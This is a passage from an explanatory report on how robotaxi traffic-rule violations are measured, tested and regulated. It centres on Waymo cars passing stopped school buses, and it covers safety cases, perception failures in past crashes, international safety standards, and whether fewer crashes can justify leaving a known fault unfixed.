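The last figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about that document. According to the post, NHTSA keeps its total confidential.

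The number of violations found depends on who checks for them. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district's police learned of the Waymo cases by reviewing this footage, not from bus drivers. Los Angeles schools had no documented cases, which could mean that the cars committed fewer violations there or that fewer buses had cameras.

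Citations are an even narrower measure, because someone has to notice the violation, report it and persuade the police to act. The period covered by "no citations since March" also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a count of violations in Waymo's own logs would be much stronger evidence.

Even a complete count of violations must be divided by the number of encounters to give a rate. The only public figure for encounters comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, who said its cars navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States. Dividing Austin's 23 violations by this national figure would understate Austin's rate. Suppose there were 3,000 encounters a week nationally for 20 weeks, or 60,000 in all, and a tenth of them were in Austin. Dividing by the national total would give one violation in about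 2,600 encounters, but the rate in Austin would be about one in 260.

The encounter count must also cover the same period as the violations. In the example with 10 violations before the repair and 15 after it, if the cars met 1,000 school buses a week before the repair and 2,000 a week after it because the fleet had grown, the violation rate would have fallen from 1 in 800 encounters to 1 in 4,800. If they met only 500 a week after the repair, the rate would have fallen only to 1 in 1,200. NHTSA's question about encounters per vehicle is therefore one of the most useful in its letter, provided that Waymo breaks the answer down by city, week and software version.

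The same applies to Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that drivers in the US illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. To work out how often drivers fail to stop, we would also need to know how many times they meet a stopped bus. A fair comparison would use the same buses over the same period, and count the drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't. Stop-arm cameras record only the drivers who pass illegally, so a district would need continuous video to count those who stop.

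If Waymo does handle 3,000 encounters a week, it could collect 30,000 in ten weeks. If none of them contained a violation, that would be enough to support a claim that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. The company would have to check every encounter and keep the relevant software unchanged during those ten weeks.

### What a test of the repair would have needed

Waymo says in the recall filing that it validated the fix before deploying it, but the filing does not describe the tests. The violations suggest what a test would have to include.

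The tester should first run every scene on the faulty August release. If that release also waits correctly in a scene, the scene can't be used to show that the repair works. If the August release drives off in 1% of runs of a scene, the tester would need about 300 clean runs of that scene on the new software to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it does better.

The length of a stop matters because the software could conclude at any point in the wait that the car was in the way. If the chance of this were 0.1% each second, the car would drive off in 1% of ten-second stops but in 11% of two-minute stops. A bus loading a wheelchair user may stand for several minutes. Many of the test scenes should therefore last longer than a typical stop, with other cars queuing behind or driving past, since these could affect the software's predictions.

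Recorded encounters are unusually helpful for checking the repair because, while the car stands still, its decisions do not change what its sensors record. An engineer can therefore replay a full stop and see whether the new software ever commands the car to move. The recording has to come from a car that waited until the signals turned off, because a car that left early did not record the rest of the wait.

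The scenes should also include different buses and lights. The two January incidents in Austin involved a 2025 Thomas Built bus and a 2023 International. Buses may have strobing or slowly flashing lamps and one stop arm or two, and dirt, low sun or a passing lorry may partly hide their signals. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson report that Waymo met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". By then, the repair had been on the road for weeks. Waymo may already have had similar data from elsewhere, but a developer should collect it before declaring a repair complete.

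Road layout changes both what the car can see and what the law requires. The Atlanta car approached from the side, while the Austin car approached from the opposite direction on a five-lane street. All US states require traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but their laws differ for four-lane roads and roads with medians. The expected behaviour in each scene must therefore follow the law of the state where the car will drive.

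The test should also include remote help, with real workers who see the video at the same quality and speed as on a normal shift. Suppose cars ask for help at one school bus in five, and a wrong "No" always makes the car drive past the bus. To keep these violations below 1 in 10,000 encounters, workers must give a wrong "No" to fewer than 1 in 2,000 of these questions. Asking two workers would help less than it seems to, because both would see the same unclear video.

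Three types of bus, four light patterns, four approaches, three waiting times and four remote responses (right, wrong, late and none) make 576 combinations. Simulation can run all of them many times, while the real workers answer a sample.

A repair can also overcorrect. If the car no longer moves near any bus, it will block public buses and ambulances, so the test should include these vehicles and still require the car to finish its route.

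A change to prediction caused the August release to break the school bus rule. A team working on that change might not have expected it to affect school buses, so developers should rerun the tests for every traffic rule on every release, whatever part of the software has changed.

Until such tests are finished, a developer can keep the cars away from the hazard. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running until it was sure the problem was fixed. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "respectfully declined to stop operating." In November 2026, by contrast, Waymo halted all its US freeway driving while it worked on a repair for cars entering closed lanes, although California had already barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

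### Was perception to blame in other cases?

In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's 2019 final report, although the crash is often described as a failure to detect her. She was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), so she was roughly 110 metres away when the sensors detected her. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car could have stopped in 42 metres.

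The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. So it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

The software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres from the point of impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at her phone.

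A perception error contributed to this crash, but the decision to discard her earlier positions made that error far more harmful. A tracker that kept them could have predicted her path even with the wrong label. The NTSB gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its system detected her as soon as she emerged from behind a double-parked SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. If that is right, the system could not have detected her any earlier, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been going more slowly. Under the same braking assumptions, a car at 17 mph needs about 8.6 metres to stop. NHTSA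 is examining how the car is meant to behave near schools, including its speed.

One of Waymo's two November 2026 recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. It had evidently detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, so the failure probably lay in how it handled losing sight of the officer. It isn't clear from Waymo's short public account whether the perception model dropped the officer from the scene or the planner stopped applying an instruction it still had.

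The evidence is most limited for Tesla's driver-supervised system, Full Self-Driving. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the system after four crashes where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Perception is an obvious possible cause, since the system relies on cameras. But a car can still slow down or alert the driver when its camera images are unclear, so a failure to do either would be a separate fault.

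In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into Tesla over traffic violations, including running red lights. Some drivers complained that the system did not detect or display the colour of the light correctly, which would be a perception fault. Others reported that the car stopped at a red light and then drove off before it changed, as Waymo's cars did behind school buses. The agency had not established a cause for either problem when it opened the investigation.

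The image on the driver's screen is also weak evidence of where the fault lies. Tesla uses an end-to-end driving model, and the part that draws the screen may not be the part that determines the path. Even if the screen shows a red light as the car drives through it, the fault may not lie in planning. Rerunning the approach with a larger or brighter light, as suggested earlier for end-to-end models, would be a better test.

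## Deciding whether a system may be released

Someone has to decide whether to release a driving system before there are any reports of violations on the road. The evidence can include a count of contradictions, a set of simulated drives, or a proof that holds only in clear weather. A safety case combines these very different kinds of evidence into one argument. It starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain and breaks that claim into smaller ones. Each smaller claim rests on evidence and on assumptions, which the developer writes down so that an assessor can challenge them.

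### A safety case for detecting pedestrians

Take a car that drives at up to 50 km/h on dry roads and needs to detect a pedestrian from 27 metres away. The developer might claim that the perception model reports visible pedestrians in the car's path too late, or not at all, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. That claim depends on all six of these:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
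| 27 metres is far enough | Measured reaction time, tracker delay and braking | Worn tyres, downhill roads |
| The test encounters resemble the operational design domain | A list of conditions, with the number of encounters in each | Conditions that nobody listed |
| The labels include every pedestrian | A second team relabels a sample | Both teams may overlook the same person in the dark |
| The violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 independent encounters without a violation | Repeated streets, or a model tuned on the test |
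| The car runs the model that was tested | Version records and a rerun on the car's own computer | A replacement camera changes the images |
| Violations after release come to light | Labelled samples of ordinary drives | A car that misses a pedestrian may log nothing unusual |

Engineers at Bosch have published lists of such doubts, which an assessor can use to find any that a developer left out. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine. One is that developers often keep training until the model meets its goals on the test data, so the test overestimates how well the model will do on the road. Another is that networks tend to be overconfident, particularly on images unlike their training data, so a high confidence score is weak evidence that a detection is right.

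Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, expanded the list to fourteen concerns and grouped them by source: the open world, the data, the network, and the way engineers evaluate it. Their example of a changing world is the electric scooter. Many detection datasets do not include scooter riders, so a detector would generally label them as pedestrians. If a prediction module then assigns them walking speed, its forecast could be badly wrong.

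More testing reduces only some of these doubts. The 95% confidence from 30,000 clean encounters applies only to the fourth row. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the six claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 74%. Another 30,000 encounters would barely change that figure, because the other five doubts would remain. The assessor may do more good by having a second team check the labels.

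The safety case for the whole car also needs separate branches for the planner's braking and for pedestrians who become visible too late.

*Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (2023) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The system ran only in a simulator and in a deliberately small operational design domain, so the safety case is more useful as a template than as evidence about a real car.

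### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A detector that misses a pedestrian may have no fault in this sense, because it runs as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

Abrecht and colleagues explain how ISO 21448 connects a weakness in perception to a hazard. Suppose a model has never seen a certain type of road sign that requires drivers to stop. This weakness matters only when the car encounters the sign, which the standard calls a triggering condition. The model then misreads the sign, and the car may fail to stop. If the model mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, there is no hazard. The standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable,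 and to keep checking that it is after release.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Developers must derive safety requirements for the model and link each one to requirements on the training and test data. They must test the model alone and then as part of the larger system. After release they must monitor it, and any modified model needs new approval before it goes back into operation.

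UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address. It also requires an independent assessment and calls for indicators that can show after release that an assumption was wrong. It does not prescribe particular road tests.

None of the three sets an acceptable violation rate. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, an earlier proposal by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, doesn't set one either. It listed 50 audit requirements in 2023, when no standard for AI in vehicles existed. One requires performance to stay within the "allowed worst-case error", which someone still has to define for each system.

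Developers using ISO 21448 can choose from several principles for deciding how much risk to accept, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe:

- The new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces.
- Its benefits outweigh the risks it adds (a "positive risk balance").
- Its risks are as low as reasonably practicable.
- It adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

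The choice of principle matters because the same car can pass one and fail another. A car that causes far fewer injuries than human drivers but sometimes runs red lights may have a positive risk balance. If a cheap software change would stop it from running red lights, however, its risk is not yet as low as reasonably practicable.

Whatever principle the developer chooses, someone has to turn it into numerical targets for each component and check that the targets are consistent. Abbaspour and colleagues give illustrative targets for a car with software that determines whether it is inside its operational design domain. The car may have at most one undesired event per million kilometres. The software must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the software makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% target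 alone would allow 1,800 errors. At 100 km/h, the stricter limit of one error in ten hours still allows one every 1,000 kilometres. The car then meets its target only if no more than one error in a thousand leads to an undesired event, and the safety case would have to include evidence for that.

### Hazards from parts not classed as safety-relevant

A developer can also leave a component out of the safety analysis. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can prevent the harm). Together, these ratings give the hazard a level from A to D, or "quality management" (QM), which carries no special safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that engineers often assume a QM component cannot create a hazard.

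One example is a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The software mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car computes a bad path, leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, the hazard gets medium ratings for severity and controllability and a low one for exposure, so it is classed as QM (quality management). ISO 21448 calls for further assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rarely the situation arises.

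Abbaspour and colleagues constructed this case and assumed that the risk was too high, so it shows how an analysis could miss a hazard but not how often that happens. The argument is still sound and does not depend on AI. Waymo's school-bus fault involved a feature for not blocking priority vehicles, which an engineer could easily have taken for a matter of courtesy. Nobody on board a driverless car can take over, so hazards that a driver could once control should have a higher rating. In the ISO 26262 table, changing controllability to its worst value would move the hands-off example from QM to level A.

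### An outside assessment of Apollo

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's safety argument, because most driving software is secret. An exception is Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assessed whether the design of Apollo 7.0's perception system was safe enough for a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway.

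The researchers described the road and its conditions, then listed its hazards and set a safety goal and a risk level for each. They turned these goals into requirements for individual components using fault trees, which trace a hazard back to the failures that could cause it. Finally, they searched Apollo's published material for design decisions that met each requirement, and recorded a reason for every verdict.

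Apollo's design met 38 of the 58 requirements, including all of those for conventional software. The 20 it failed were all specific to machine learning, and made up most of the requirements of that kind. This suggests that the developers applied established software practice well but had fewer solutions for problems that practice does not cover.

The study did not test whether the car drove safely. A safeguard included in the design can still fail on the road, and Baidu may have done work on its models and data that it did not publish. Version 7.0 is also several years old. An assessor should use the result of 38 out of 58 to question a developer about the remaining 20 items, not as a safety score of 66%.

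### Who must show that the car obeys traffic law

Most of the standards above are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. As of late 2026, laws differ mainly in whether a developer must show compliance with traffic rules before release.

| Law | Who must show compliance | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | The manufacturer, to an authority or assessor | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Safety case, audit, simulation, track and road tests |
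| EU type approval | The manufacturer, to an approval authority | Before release, with reports afterwards | Documents, audit and tests |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company responsible for how the car drives, to the government | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Set by regulations under the Act |
| US federal law | Nobody before release | After release, if a defect appears | Incident reports, investigations and recalls |

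The newest rules come from the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, which in June 2026 adopted the same requirements as both UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Countries that apply the UN Regulation, which falls under a 1958 agreement, will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the global version, which falls under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. A country that votes for a global regulation only has to consider adopting it, and Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that Canada will need its own regulation to make the rules enforceable.

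The UN rules require a system to obey traffic law as well as avoid collisions. The manufacturer must also show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers also need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the product, and must show that their simulators are credible. According to Bennett Jones, the rules exclude systems that keep learning while they drive, so an authority can at least assess a fixed version.

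The UN rules contain few numbers, however. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told a session in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Even the benchmark of a "competent and careful" driver is open to interpretation. A British proposal from May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it applies that benchmark. The manufacturer might compare the car with a model of a reference driver, or define the behaviour expected in each situation. Two manufacturers could therefore pass with different violation rates at the same junction.

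The EU already has its own approval system for fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which requires them to comply with the traffic rules of the country where they drive. As adopted, the regulation covered vehicles built in small series, and the European Commission planned to add requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. Cars that drive themselves only part of the time fall under a separate UN regulation on automated lane keeping. New UN regulations enter EU law through publication in the Official Journal, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025).

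Britain comes closest to making a violation rate a condition of release. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car falls short after release, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. But the Act does not give a figure for "acceptably low", and in 2025 the government said it did not expect the full scheme to be in place until the second half of 2027.

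US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none requires an automated driving system to obey traffic rules. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with defects that create an unreasonable risk, and NHTSA can order a recall if they refuse. States write the traffic laws, and some also set their own conditions for deployment. To get a deployment permit in California, developers must certify that their driverless cars are designed to obey the state's vehicle code.

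A federal requirement to show compliance before release would be a large change. NHTSA asked for views on the draft UN rules in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), partly to decide how the rules could relate to future US action. Without such a requirement, a violation on a public road is often the first evidence federal officials see.

### Can fewer crashes make up for breaking a rule?

Waymo's main argument is that its cars crash less than human drivers. Two peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, support this, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both. Over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, the cars' rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and their rate of crashes reported to the police was 55% lower. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles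 at intersections.

Insurance data show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, third-party claims were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for bodily injury than the benchmark for human drivers. Compared with drivers of new cars with modern assistance features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

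These differences are too large to be easily explained by the choice of benchmark. However, people do not report every minor crash, whereas Waymo must report its own, so the researchers have to estimate how many human crashes are missing. The method also requires the operator's mileage, so researchers cannot use it to assess companies that keep theirs private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all US operators, but the mix cannot show whether crashes are rarer.

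A lower death rate is harder to demonstrate. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. The US has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had two or three over that distance. Even with no deaths, a system would have to drive about 250 million miles to show a lower rate with 95% confidence.

The crash record also provides little evidence of whether a fleet obeys a particular rule. Suppose one in 100,000 illegal school bus passes injures a child. A fleet that illegally passed 1,000 school buses a year would then injure a child about once a century, so its crash record would look the same as if the fleet had stopped for every bus.

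Waymo's supporters can use that arithmetic to argue against the suspension that the Austin school district asked for. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars have 80% fewer, and the fleet drives 50,000 miles a week in the city during school bus hours. If human drivers took over all of those miles for ten weeks, they would have 1.2 more injury crashes. Under the same assumptions, even 100 illegal passes would injure 0.001 children on average.

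This is a serious argument, but its inputs are uncertain. Robotaxis drive some miles empty, which nobody would need to replace, and some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. Nobody has measured how often an illegal pass by a driverless car injures a child, and the rate for human drivers may not apply. A pass close to the students, like the one in Atlanta, creates more danger than one in a far lane.

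Regulators and school districts also have reasons that do not depend on the average. Children cross in front of a bus because they expect traffic to stop, so they bear a risk for the benefit of the robotaxi's passengers. One software fault affects every car in the fleet, and fleets are growing. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency forecast of 700,000 to three million robotaxis by 2035, up from 8,000 in the United States and China in 2025. If the violation rate per car stayed the same, that growth would multiply the number of violations by at least 87.

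US recall law follows the same reasoning, because a recall depends on whether a particular defect creates an unreasonable risk. Waymo had to recall its cars for the school-bus fault regardless of its overall crash rate. The UN rules and the British Act likewise make obeying traffic law a condition separate from safety, so a good crash record cannot satisfy it. They also use a stricter benchmark than most crash comparisons. They compare the system with a competent and careful driver, who would not pass a stopped school bus even though many human drivers do.

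The crash record is the right evidence for deciding whether a city is better off with robotaxis, but it is poor evidence for deciding whether to leave a known fault in place, because the developer can usually remove the fault and keep most of the benefit. A developer that won't restrict its cars while a repair is unproven should have to show how many more crashes the restriction would cause, using mileage from the affected hours and streets instead of a national average.
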